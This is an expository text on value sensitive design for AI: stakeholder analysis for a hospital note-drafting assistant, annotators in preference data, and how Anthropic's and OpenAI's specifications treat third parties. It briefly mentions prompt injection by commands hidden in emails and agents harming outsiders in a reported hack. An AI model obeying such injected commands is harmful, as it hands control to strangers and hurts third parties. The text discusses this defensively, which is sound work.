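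### Drawing up the list

Friedman and colleagues warn that no checklist is enough to guide good practice, but their advice on stakeholders comes down to six steps.

1. List roles instead of persons, and define each role clearly.
2. Separate direct stakeholders, who interact with the technology or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who rarely or never do but whom it still affects.
3. Name as many indirect roles as possible.
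4. Note the likely benefits and harms for each role, including harms to society and the environment.
5. If the list is too long, give priority to people whom the technology affects strongly, particularly where a moral issue is involved, and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. Record the reasons for each choice.
6. Check the list by talking to people and watching them work, then revise it.

The first step matters because one person can hold several roles with different interests, and a list of people would hide any conflict between those interests. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a planner who uses software to simulate transport plans for the region where she lives. She is a direct stakeholder as a planner and an indirect one as a resident. Similarly, a doctor may want complete notes about her patients, but if she becomes a patient at her own hospital, she may not want colleagues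 to read about her depression.

Researchers can also get more out of an interview by asking participants to answer from more than one role. In the study of phones for monitoring teenagers, Czeskis and others asked participants to answer first as a parent who uses the app, and then as a parent whose teenager has a friend monitored with it. The plaza study suggests that switching roles can change people's answers, though imagining a role may not have the same effect as being in it.

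### The hospital's list

For the note-drafting assistant, a first attempt might look like this:

| Role | Type | Possible benefit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Direct | Less typing | Blame for an invented examination she signed off |
| Night nurse | Direct | Finds a patient's history quickly | Misses a drinking problem that the draft left out |
| Billing clerk | Direct | A complete list of procedures | Bills for a procedure that never happened |
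| Patient | Indirect | A doctor who looks at her instead of the keyboard | Wrong treatment, a refused insurance claim, loss of privacy |
| Relative mentioned in the consultation | Indirect | Little | Health details in a file he doesn't know about |
| Typist who used to prepare the notes | Indirect | Little | Loses her job |

Some of these entries depend on how the hospital uses the software. Patients also become direct stakeholders if the hospital lets them read their notes online.

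Suppose the team has time to interview people in four of the six roles. Patients should clearly be included, because a wrong note can injure them and they did not choose the software. Typists should be included too, because the effect on each of them is severe, even though there are few of them. The team also needs doctors and nurses, who know how people on the ward use notes. It could leave out the billing clerks, because billing mistakes can usually be reversed and the finance department will raise its concerns anyway. Leaving out relatives is harder to justify, but the team might have the software omit their names, which would protect them a little without requiring anyone to find them.

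Some patients cannot take part because they are unconscious or have dementia. Friedman and colleagues want representatives of the affected group to speak for such people, or advocates if that is impossible.

The sixth step is needed because people working at a desk overlook some roles. Someone who spends a day on the ward might notice that interpreters attend many consultations and that the software attributes their words to the patient, which a person who had read only the product description would probably miss. In an earlier project on a phone app for bus passengers, the researchers' stakeholder analysis identified bus drivers as important indirect stakeholders.

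### The list for the model underneath

The company that trained the assistant's underlying model could try the same procedure. It would start with the people who type requests, the businesses that build products on the model and everyone who reads its output. But it would soon have trouble listing the indirect stakeholders, because they differ with each use, and the whole hospital list covers only one use. When a teenager uses the model for homework, it affects her teacher and perhaps classmates who did their own work. When a lawyer uses it to draft a contract, the indirect stakeholders include the other party and its employees.

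The main difficulty in listing the stakeholders of a general-purpose model is that roles such as "patient" and "other party to the contract" come from a use, and nobody has a complete list of the model's uses. The number of people matters less. A city's transport system also affects millions, yet planners can list passengers, drivers and residents without much trouble. The plaza researchers could at least start with the people in front of their camera. Agents make the task even harder because they can harm outsiders whom no intended use would suggest, as in the Hugging Face hack mentioned in CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

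Some roles recur whatever the use. Users mention other people by name in what they type. Some people receive a letter or a decision without knowing that a model helped to write it. Others wrote the text used to train the model, or were paid to judge its outputs. A developer can list these roles before release and leave the rest to the businesses that know their own settings. The hospital would then be responsible for considering the interpreter, and the developer for considering the people users mention.

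A developer could also ask a language model to write the list. This would speed up the third VSD step, naming as many roles as possible, but would not replace the sixth. The list would probably reflect what people have already written about a product, so it would most easily miss roles that nobody has written about, often because the people in them have little influence. Researchers could test the list by comparing it with one based on interviews and observation. They could weigh each omission by the harm it conceals, so that leaving out the interpreter would make the result poor even if the list named forty plausible roles.

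In *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence Coordination by Means of a Value Sensitive Design Approach*, Umbrello (2019) avoided the open-ended list by starting from a political process. He analyzed evidence given to a UK House of Lords committee on AI, set up in 2017, and the committee's final report. He argued that very different groups shared some values on which they could cooperate. This is a practical start because the groups have already come forward. But most people who submit evidence to Parliament already have some voice, so this approach is likely to miss people such as hospital typists.

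### Where to stop

The most obvious way to shorten the list of stakeholders is to prioritize those whom the technology affects most severely, and Friedman and colleagues put this first in their advice on priorities. For example, a false diagnosis matters more than an ugly layout. They also count large groups that a technology affects only mildly, so that a small loss of privacy for millions of people is not overlooked in favor of a few dramatic cases.

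This advice omits probability. Without it, any imaginable harm would add another group to the list of stakeholders, and since some people fear that AI could destroy humanity, the list would include everyone. But a low probability per conversation can still produce many cases of harm. If one conversation in a million leads to serious harm, a billion conversations will lead to about a thousand cases. A developer therefore has to estimate the risk across all uses of the model, which is difficult without knowing what those uses are.

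Lack of voice is a less common criterion, but it may be the most useful one for a developer with limited time. Users can complain or cancel their subscriptions, and businesses can negotiate contracts, so a developer will probably hear about serious harms to either group eventually. It is much less likely to hear from a person whose illness is mentioned in a relative's file. People can be vulnerable and still have a voice, as when a very sick patient has a determined daughter who gets the hospital's attention. Lack of voice does not by itself make a harm serious, so the criterion works best for choosing among groups that face harms of similar severity.

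All four criteria require judgement, so different teams could reasonably produce different lists. VSD's fifth step helps by requiring a team to write down its reasons. Someone can then point out, for example, that the team left out the typists because it assumed they would find other work.

### Whose judgement goes into preference data

In RLHF, the judgement of the annotators who compare outputs counts most directly. Developers choose them because they are available, can follow instructions and can judge many outputs in a day. Annotators are direct stakeholders in the model in a narrow sense, since they read its output and depend on the work for income. But most will never use the hospital's assistant or appear in its notes.

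Some annotators will also be patients. An annotator with a history of heavy drinking may have strong views about what belongs in a medical record, but the developer asks him only to follow a set of instructions and choose the better of two notes. Nobody asks what he would want left out of his own file. Recruiting patients as annotators would therefore solve only part of the problem, because the developer would also have to ask them about their experience as patients.

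RLHF annotators can recognize some flaws in a note without being affected by it. They can judge its spelling, and often its politeness and clarity, and a trained annotator may judge some medical facts better than the patient can. But they can't reliably judge a note when its quality depends on things only the affected people know, such as whether a remark about drinking will reach an employer. For general-purpose models, relying on unaffected annotators also means assuming that their instructions already cover the interests of everyone outside the conversation. Whoever writes those instructions is then doing a kind of stakeholder analysis, whether or not they record it.

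### Whose instructions Claude follows

Developers also publish behaviour specifications, which state how their models should act. Anthropic's specification for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution*, distinguishes between people whose instructions Claude should give weight to and people whose interests it should give weight to. The first group, called "principals", consists of Anthropic, operators (businesses and individuals who build products on Claude) and users. Everyone else, including other people in the conversation, belongs only to the second group.

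These roles do not match VSD's. A principal is someone with authority over the model, while a stakeholder is someone the model affects. If the hospital's supplier had built the assistant on Claude, the roles would look roughly like this:

| Person | In VSD | In Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Software supplier | Direct stakeholder | Operator |
| Doctor giving instructions to the assistant | Direct stakeholder | User |
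| Night nurse reading the note | Direct stakeholder | Someone whose interests count |
| Patient | Indirect stakeholder | Someone whose interests count |

Even the doctor's position depends on how the supplier builds the product. Anthropic notes that some operators run automated processes with no human user. If the software automatically turned each recording into a note, the doctor would read Claude's output without being one of Claude's principals.

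Suppose the patient says during the consultation, "Please don't write down the part about my drinking." Under the constitution, Claude should treat instructions inside documents and other material as information, and decide what to do based on its principals' guidance. Claude should therefore consider the patient's request as information about what she wants, but need not obey it.

This rule makes sense because if Claude obeyed anyone whose words reached it, a stranger could take control of it by hiding a command in an email. Even without malice, it could hardly follow the patient, the insurer and the night nurse at once. But these reasons only concern whom a model should obey while it is working. They don't justify leaving patients out when the supplier decides how the assistant should handle such requests, because interviewing patients in advance doesn't give them control of the software.

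Anthropic gives several protections to people who are not Claude's principals. Claude should refuse an operator's instructions if following them would cause significant harm to third parties. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent that side's interests. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want without violating safety codes that protect other people. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because contractors do not usually write their own safety codes, whereas Anthropic both trains the model and writes the constitution.

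Claude should weigh a possible harm by factors that include its probability, severity and reversibility, how many people it would affect, how vulnerable they are, whether the person consented, and whether Claude would cause the harm directly. These factors overlap with three of the four criteria for shortening a stakeholder list. The fourth, lack of voice, is missing, although vulnerability covers some of the same people. But Claude is meant to weigh these factors during a conversation, when it has little time and usually hears only one side.

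Anthropic also suggests imagining that 1,000 different users had sent the same message, and choosing the best response to all of them. This comes close to listing roles instead of persons. For a question about dangerous household chemicals, the senders might include worried parents, curious students and a few people who want to hurt someone. But the exercise starts from the people who ask and includes others only as possible victims of a request, so it would do little to bring the interpreter or the typist to mind.

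Even when an outsider's interests are obvious, Claude's options are limited. In one of the constitution's examples, Claude discovers during a task that an operator is organizing a fraud that will harm thousands of people. Anthropic wants Claude to prefer raising concerns or declining to continue over drastic action on its own, because it may lack context or someone may be deceiving it. This is prudent, but although Claude would refuse to help the fraudster, the victims would probably get no warning.

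### People outside the conversation in OpenAI's Model Spec

The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's behaviour specification, lists preventing its models from "causing serious harm to users or others" as one of the company's three goals. The patient is among those "others". But *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that these goals are not direct instructions to the model. OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, rather than pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative.

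OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values: a model should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves, and show care.

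Two of these values, care and minimizing harm, bear most directly on outsiders. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected", and minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. This wording is closer to VSD than a bare ban on serious harm, because it lets a model consider how a note affects a patient even when the effect is minor. However, OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, and CNA reports that this means the intent of users, developers and OpenAI, so the patient has interests but again has no authority over the model.

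Another change concerns side effects, through which a model's work often affects outsiders. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that controlling and communicating side effects is now a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorization. In OpenAI's scheme, a user can generally change defaults at that level. This makes sense when the side effect is an extra file on the user's own computer, but less sense when a doctor authorizes something that disadvantages a patient, though the rules on harm still apply.

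It is unclear how much difference the revision will make. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Conflicts between users and outsiders are often difficult because the user's request may be reasonable and the harm to someone else small but real. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

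Neither company's use of this language is evidence that it borrowed from VSD. "Stakeholder" was a common word in management long before Friedman used it. Anthropic applies it both to Claude's principals and to everyone whose interests matter. Lawyers, engineers and regulators have also long had to consider third parties.

### What a place on the list is worth

The most serious objection to stakeholder analysis is that it gives stakeholders no power. The hospital can list its patients, interview them sympathetically and then buy the software anyway. This may make matters worse, since managers can now say that they consulted patients. The typist is in an even weaker position, because the managers who ask for her opinion may also fire her.

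Friedman and colleagues recognize this problem when they discuss low-level employees, such as assembly-line workers, who have little control over the systems they use. They recommend giving such people real opportunities to contribute, with as little risk to themselves as possible. At the hospital, an outsider could interview the typists and keep their names from management.

They also recommend agreeing at the start on which values a project explicitly supports, so that less powerful people can appeal to something the organization has already accepted. In the transport planning project, the designers tended to favour environmental values, but the project was committed to treating different values even-handedly. The team held regular design reviews to check that it kept this commitment. These reviews restrained the designers, who are among the most powerful people in any project.

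Another VSD method, value dams, goes further by removing design options that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly oppose. If the hospital applied it to patients who object to recording, a minority could block a feature that most people liked. But the hospital decides whether to use the method and whose objections count. The VSD reply therefore shows how an organization can share power if it wants to, but leaves open how patients could obtain power from one that doesn't.

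That takes rules that someone else can enforce. Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* describes one in Anthropic's usage policy, which applies to the businesses that use Claude. When Claude makes recommendations affecting a person's health or finances, a qualified human must be able to review them, and the person concerned must know that AI was involved. A plain summary of a consultation might not count as a recommendation, but a suggested dose would. The patient cannot enforce this rule herself, because the agreement is between Anthropic and its customer, and being told about the software does not by itself let her refuse it. According to Infobae, OpenAI has invited the public to comment on the Spec's values and trade-offs, but a patient would first have to know that a model wrote her notes and that the Spec affects how it does so.

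But none of these protections can work without a list of stakeholders. A law that let patients refuse recording would have to specify who counts as a patient and whether a relative they mention also has rights. An interpreter in the room will not be protected until someone notices her and adds her to the list.

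## Interviews and workshops compared with crowdsourced preference data

After adding the interpreter to its list, the hospital still has to find out what she and the others want from a note. It could pay several hundred people to compare drafts and then train the note-drafting assistant on their choices, or it could interview twenty people for an hour each. Machine-learning researchers mostly collect comparisons and VSD researchers mostly conduct interviews, though several teams have recently tried to get some of the advantages of both.

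### What a comparison records

According to *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, the annotators who mark the better of two outputs are usually a small group of paid contractors, who take instructions from an even smaller group of the developer's employees. Many datasets contain little information about who the annotators were or why they chose as they did. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to fill this gap with *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*.

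To turn choices into scores, developers often use the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for output A, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. This is the equation for the nurse's choice of videos with β = 1, applied to a crowd instead of one person. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a single pair, the best fit makes the probability equal to the share of annotators who chose A, so the difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A.

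Suppose draft A mentions a patient's drinking, draft B leaves it out, and 600 of 1,000 annotators choose A. The difference in reward is ln(600/400), or about 0.41.

Two different crowds could produce this number. In one, 600 people firmly believe that a medical record must be complete, and 400 believe just as firmly that the remark is none of the hospital's business. In the other, all 1,000 find the drafts about equally good, and each would choose A six times out of ten. The hospital should treat these cases differently, because the first is a conflict over confidentiality, which it might settle by asking each patient, while in the second it can use either draft.

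The last stage of RLHF can turn this modest difference into a nearly fixed rule. Suppose the original model writes both kinds of draft equally often, and the penalty for straying from that model has weight w. Ideal training then produces a model that writes A and B in the ratio e^(0.41/w) to 1. If w is 1, the model writes A 60% of the time, which matches the share of the crowd that prefers A. If w is 0.1, the ratio is about 58 to 1, and the 400 objectors almost never get the draft they want.

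The formula causes only part of the problem, because developers lose much of the information when they pool the answers. If they recorded who made each choice and showed everyone several similar pairs, they would see the first crowd split into two consistent camps, but not the second. They could then train a separate reward model for each camp, though they still wouldn't know what the camps disagreed about.

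A choice also doesn't show how strongly someone feels. If the 600 rate A at 70 out of 100 and B at 65, while the 400 rate A at 10 and B at 80, then A wins the vote, but B has the higher average rating, 71 against 46. Ratings are hard to compare between people, though, because one person may give a 70 where another who feels the same gives a 50.

### Ratings that keep track of the raters

Kirk's team decided the extra information was worth this problem. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through an online platform for paid research participants. Each first completed a survey in which they described, in their own words, how an AI should behave. They then held up to six conversations with language models: two about anything they liked, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial.

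Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued talking to the highest-rated model. Afterwards, they rated possible reasons for their choice and wrote feedback averaging 29 words. Participants received no guidelines on what makes an answer good. This produced 68,371 scored responses, each linked to a profile of the person who scored it.

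In the survey, people broadly agreed that factual, fluent and helpful answers were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. Ratings of whether an AI should reflect their values averaged 54 and varied far more. The survey ratings also correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for choosing a model. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the task's design may partly explain this. Even so, a hospital that only surveyed people about what makes a good note should not assume it knows which notes they would choose.

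Model rankings in the dataset also depend on who does the rating. In repeated random samples of 100 people, the top ten models had fairly similar support, so a sample of that size was a poor guide to which was best. One model fell four places when only Americans' ratings were counted, and another rose seven places when only Africans' were. In a further test, the researchers let 100 people choose one model for everybody. Models chosen by all-white American samples served the population as a whole slightly better than those chosen by representative samples, but left non-white participants worse off, which a developer who checked only the average would have missed.

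The most widely preferred model in the American sample won only 45% of the time against three randomly chosen rivals. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone. That is reasonable, though the model still won clearly more often than the 25% expected by chance.

Despite its range, PRISM includes only English speakers who do paid online tasks, and they are disproportionately white, Western and educated. The researchers also told the models to limit answers to 50 words, which would rule out most medical notes. Participants could rate only what the models had written, so someone who disliked all four answers for the same reason could explain this only in the feedback box, and nobody would ask a follow-up question.

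### What people say in interviews and workshops

In a semi-structured interview, the researcher prepares a list of questions but can change the order and follow up on unexpected answers. For their study of prayer, Kwon and colleagues wrote new questions for each participant after reading two weeks of that person's diary. One woman had written about receiving a response from God, so they asked how she recognized and interpreted such responses.

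Interviews reveal the reasons for people's preferences. One man in the study was dissatisfied with the prayers ChatGPT wrote for him. He said he needed time to work through his experiences while praying, and ChatGPT had written everything for him. He was happier with a Bible app that asked him questions, even though it was more work. A developer with only a ranking of the two products would have learned only that he preferred the app, and might have tried to improve ChatGPT's prose.

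People can also explain when a value matters to them and when it doesn't. Praying with others made some participants more diligent and gave them a sense of belonging. But one woman said that if she cried in church and noticed someone watching, she could no longer pray deeply. An average rating for "community" would probably fall in the middle and describe neither experience. Kwon and colleagues argue that a majority preference for one experience would not invalidate the other. In a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled choices, by contrast, every disagreement reduces the difference between two scores.

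*Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 researchers who use language models in their work. For two weeks, participants kept a "misalignment diary" of responses that didn't fit the situation. They then met in four workshops of about three hours, where they discussed what had happened, why it bothered them and which values were at stake. The organizers deliberately gave them no list of values.

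Many diary entries described ordinary failures, such as invented sources. Others concerned research ethics. One participant asked for advice on handling distress among the people she studied, and the model told her that her design would be inconsistent unless she included people in the middle of a mental health crisis. In discussing how users should respond to such problems, several groups concluded that choosing not to use the model could be right. One participant proposed daily limits on use. People who are asked only to choose between two outputs cannot give answers like these.

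Scenarios help when people have no experience to draw on. Liao and Muller asked volunteers to finish the story about the robot nanny and found that interviews revealed people's reasons for their choices, including how they ranked values and where those values conflicted. *AI Alignment Dialogues* (2023) used scenarios in focus groups instead of individual interviews so that participants would comment on one another's experiences. At the hospital, a patient might explain why she wants her drinking left out of the note, and the night nurse might describe a patient who went into withdrawal when nobody on the ward knew about the drinking. Either might change her mind, or at least learn what the other fears.

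These studies describe a few people in detail, often those who are easy to reach. Kwon and colleagues invited members of any religion but recruited eight Christians aged 20 to 28, seven of them women. Arzberger's team recruited through personal academic networks. Both studies show what some people care about and why, but they cannot show how common these concerns are.

### From focus groups to rules

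Researchers were asking communities to help design algorithms before chatbots became popular. In 2018, Haiyi Zhu and colleagues proposed value-sensitive algorithm design and applied it on Wikipedia. Kwon and colleagues describe it as a method in which stakeholders guide the important decisions throughout the development of a machine-learning system. In 2019, *WeBuildAI*, by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, presented a framework for communities to develop algorithmic policies together. Both projects consulted people about a particular community's system.

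In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) used a similar approach for general-purpose chatbots. All of them, including Gabriel, worked at Google DeepMind. *STELA* credits VSD with a long record of using participatory methods and cites Friedman's 1996 article. This documents VSD's influence at a company that trains language models, though the methods themselves, such as focus groups, are common across the social sciences.

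The team worked in four stages:

1. Experts on hate speech listed themes relevant to four groups in the United States: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. The team used a language model to generate conversations on these themes and selected ambiguous ones.
2. The team held two 90-minute focus groups with each community, 44 people in all. Participants rated each conversation for appropriateness beforehand, discussed it, then rated it again.
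3. Two researchers turned the comments into rules. If only one of them had noticed a rule, they kept it.
4. Experts checked whether the rules matched what participants had said.

In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asked about a doctoral scholarship. The chatbot replied that after five years as a software engineer, the user was no longer "underprivileged". One participant said the chatbot should have admitted it couldn't tell and sent the user to someone who could. Participants in several groups made similar objections, which became a rule against assuming things about users that they haven't stated.

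The finished set has 38 rules. Bergman and colleagues compared it with the rules developers had published for Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. About 21% of the labels they gave to the community rules concerned impartiality, compared with 4% for Sparrow's rules and none for Claude's or Llama 2's. Avoiding harm accounted for 11% of the labels for the community rules, compared with between 30% and 73% for the developers' rules.

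The difference in harm rules is easy to overinterpret because the researchers removed or toned down very toxic conversations to protect participants, who therefore saw few of the answers most likely to prompt a rule against harm. The team acknowledges that its selection of conversations left gaps. The greater demand for impartiality is more informative because it came up in every group, but 44 people cannot represent four communities of many millions. The study also did not train a model on the rules, so nobody knows how such a model would behave.

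### Public votes on a constitution

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), a group from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, trained a model on rules from the public. They used constitutional AI, in which a language model, instead of an annotator, judges which of two outputs better follows a set of principles, normally written by developers. The public's rules were therefore still turned into pairwise comparisons before they reached the model being trained.

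The team recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, sex, income and region, and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After removing duplicates, nonsense and statements it considered irrelevant, the team had 275 left.

To select statements with broad support, the team sorted voters into opinion groups by how they voted, which produced two groups, and calculated a score for each statement s:

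GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

GAC stands for group-aware consensus. A statement needed a GAC score of about 0.72 to be included, equivalent to roughly 85% support in both groups. If 95% of the larger group agreed but only 60% of the smaller one did, the statement would score 0.57 and be excluded, even though about 83% of all voters supported it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". This is only partly right, because the multiplication gives a large dissenting group something close to a veto. But small minorities get no such protection unless they appear as a separate group. If the hospital held a vote like this, people with a history of heavy drinking would probably be spread across both groups, and their objections would barely change the score.

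The rule also favors statements that nobody could object to. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* criticizes the public constitution for principles such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities". An interviewer could have asked which qualities the person had in mind.

The researchers made many decisions themselves. They wrote 21 statements to start the voting, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. They kept 95 ideas to match the number in Anthropic's. They removed the proposal that an AI should report illegal activity, reasoning that a chatbot could not do so. An agent with access to email can, so developers now have to take a position on whether it should, as Anthropic does in its example of Claude discovering a fraud. Huang and colleagues are unusually open about these decisions and published their data and code, so others can repeat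 the calculation with different choices.

They then trained two models, one on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's. The first showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test and performed about as well as the second on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the second refused.

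It is less clear whether the model did what the public had asked, because Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure this. *C3AI* (2025) points out that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle in its constitution. A lower bias score is welcome, but participants can't tell from it whether their rule on, say, honesty had any effect.

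### An interview with a language model

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* proposes a way to interview people on a larger scale. GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, each about one of three difficult requests to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework.

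If a participant answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked what they paid attention to when making such a choice, or about a time they had lived by that value. It then wrote a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, which the participant could edit until satisfied. This gave participants more control over the wording than those in *STELA* had, where experts checked the rules on participants' behalf. The cards also separate different meanings of the same word. For "honesty", one card is about matching claims to the evidence, while another is about noticing how one's words might mislead.

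GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person in each story had become wiser. When most agreed, the authors drew an arrow from the old value's card to the new one's. They call the resulting network of 85 values and 100 arrows a moral graph. They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, which raises a card's rank for each arrow leading to it, and raises it more if the arrow comes from a highly ranked card.

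The median session took 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a card. About 89% felt that the process represented them well. On questions about legitimacy, participants rated it higher than similar samples rated a vote like the one Huang's team held.

Participants' satisfaction is only weak evidence that the graph is right. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so the question was leading, and the authors acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. Participants also endorsed cards from other scenarios about as often as cards from their own (38.3% versus 38.2%). The authors take this as a sign that the values generalize, but it could equally mean that the cards are worded so broadly that they seem wise almost anywhere, which is close to their own complaint about the public constitution. Training a model on the graph would help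 settle this, but they leave that to future work.

### Language models in place of participants

In the moral graph study, people still supplied the answers. Other researchers use language models to interpret what people have already written or to estimate what they would say.

For *LLM Use for Mental Health*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 112,698 social media posts about chatbots and mental health. They had GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, label each post using a list of twelve values from the VSD literature. Reading that many posts by hand would have taken years. But this method could identify only the values on the list, and it didn't involve asking anyone what a post meant.

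Li and colleagues had two people check the labels for 100 posts and report high agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure like kappa) of 0.95 for values. However, the checkers judged labels the model had already assigned, and people often accept a plausible label they would not have chosen themselves. In the plaza study, a second coder applied the manual to the interviews, which is a harder test.

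*Chain of Alignment* (2024) comes closer to simulating participants. The researchers asked a representative sample of Americans how a chatbot should handle subjects such as suicide and received over 1,000 statements. Nobody could vote on them all, so the researchers predicted the missing votes, then combined real and predicted votes for groups defined by age, religion, party and other characteristics. This is sensible when the real votes show clear patterns, but riskier for unusual opinions, because a predicted vote can only extend patterns already in the data.

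Kirk and colleagues note that the cost of human feedback encourages developers to simulate people with language models. Their results give reason for caution about building simulated people from demographic profiles. In PRISM, people's characteristics did not fully predict even the topics they raised, and people who asked nearly the same question still disagreed about the answers. A model given Kim and colleagues' profiles, which drew on people's own writing, still got more than four in ten poll answers about religion wrong.

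Interviews are harder to simulate with a language model than polls, because the useful answer is often one that the researcher did not expect. In the plaza study, men's answers depended on whether they had the screen in front of them or only imagined it. A simulated patient's answers have the same limitation as those of the men who imagined the screen, since the model has never had an insurer refuse a claim because of a remark in a note. The hospital could reasonably use a language model to practise its questions and find confusing ones, but it would be unwise to count the model's answers as data.

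### Depth and scale

The studies differ in what they collected, and only one of the teams trained a model on the results.

| Study | People | Method | Result | Trained a model on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues | 8, then 21 | Diaries and interviews, then reactions to designs | Four values in prayer | No |
| Arzberger and colleagues | 12 | Diaries and workshops | Values at risk, ideas for interfaces | No |
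| Bergman and colleagues | 44 | Focus groups | 38 rules | No |
| *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* | 500 | Interviews by GPT-4 | 85 linked values | No |
| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 | Statements and votes | A constitution | Yes |
| Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 | Survey, ratings and comments | 68,371 scores | No |

*CALMA* (2025) distinguishes between finding out which values a model should consider and finding out where people stand on those values. It places *STELA* and the public constitution in the first category and PRISM in the second. The hospital needs both kinds of information. It could learn from preference comparisons that most people want shorter notes, but only if it had thought to vary the length. It would not learn that patients worry about insurers unless the patients had a chance to say so.

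Interviews cost more per person than crowdsourcing, but a whole interview project may still cost less. Bergman and colleagues paid each participant $150, or $6,600 in total. PRISM participants earned £9 an hour for about 70 minutes, which comes to nearly £16,000 in total, or about 23 pence per scored response. The larger expense in qualitative work is analysis, because twice as many interviews take twice as much reading, whereas a reward model can use twice as many comparisons with hardly any extra human work.

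Ratings are also easier to reproduce, since anyone can download PRISM and repeat the calculations. Arzberger and colleagues, by contrast, chose not to measure agreement between their two coders, because they regard interpretation as part of the method and wanted to preserve different readings. That is a respectable position in qualitative research, but a hospital that must explain to a regulator why its software leaves out certain remarks would probably do better with the plaza team's approach of using a written manual and a second coder.

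Preference data still involves interpretation, though its numerical form can make this harder to see. Someone decides what the annotators' instructions say, which outputs to compare and whether to pool the answers. Interview studies usually describe the equivalent decisions in their methods sections, but for a commercial reward model they may not be reported anywhere.

The qualitative studies also have a practical weakness, as the table's last column shows. Preference data is already in the form that training requires, but someone has to turn an interview into something a developer can use. If nobody does, consulting people may have no effect on the product. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed a 2023 programme in which OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to participate in AI. They found that the teams shared several unspoken assumptions,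 and they encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. Kirk and colleagues also note that their own participants do not normally share in the profits from models trained on human feedback.

*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses both methods in sequence. People from five African communities first rated AI-generated stories individually. The researchers then held 15 focus groups, three in each community, where participants explained why they had agreed or disagreed. The hospital could do the same with its notes by recording who preferred which draft, finding the pairs on which patients and nurses disagreed, and inviting some of each group to discuss them. In the example of the 1,000 annotators, one afternoon of discussion would probably be enough to find out whether the 400 were undecided or angry.

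## Value tensions and the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness

Even if the 400 annotators who wanted the patient's drinking left out of the note are angry, the hospital still has to decide what to write. VSD researchers call this a value tension, where supporting one value, or one party's value, hinders another. A standard example in machine learning is the conflict between helping a user and avoiding harm. The two fields handle such conflicts differently, and the difference matters most to small groups who object strongly.

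### Within a person, between people and with an institution

Friedman and colleagues describe value tensions at every level from one individual to whole nations. A nurse who wants both to watch videos and to sleep has a tension within herself. A patient who wants her drinking kept out of the record has a tension with the night nurse, who needs to know about it, and may also have one with the hospital as an institution, which wants a complete record in case she sues.

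The same two values can conflict within one person or between people. A *Glossary* for case studies in technology law, policy and design gives the example of an adolescent who wants experiences that are fun but also safe. She may argue about this with her parents or only with herself. The difference matters because a nurse can settle her own conflict by setting a bedtime, but she has no right to settle a patient's conflict for them.

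In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) distinguishes conflicts between values from conflicts between stakeholders. A lighter car uses less energy but has less room for safety features, so even a designer working alone would face a conflict between sustainability and safety. Stakeholders may disagree about whether a value is relevant, how important it is, what it means, or what it requires of the product. A doctor and a patient who both care about privacy could still disagree about whether hiding a name is enough to protect it.

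The Delft Design for Values Institute's *Values Never Conflict, Only Practices Do* argues that apparent conflicts between values lie in the practices around them, which people can redesign. This is a useful working assumption because it keeps a team looking for a better design before it sacrifices any value. But it is too optimistic as a general claim. If a patient wants nobody on the ward to know about her drinking and the night nurse needs to know, a new screen layout won't satisfy both.

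### Value dams and flows

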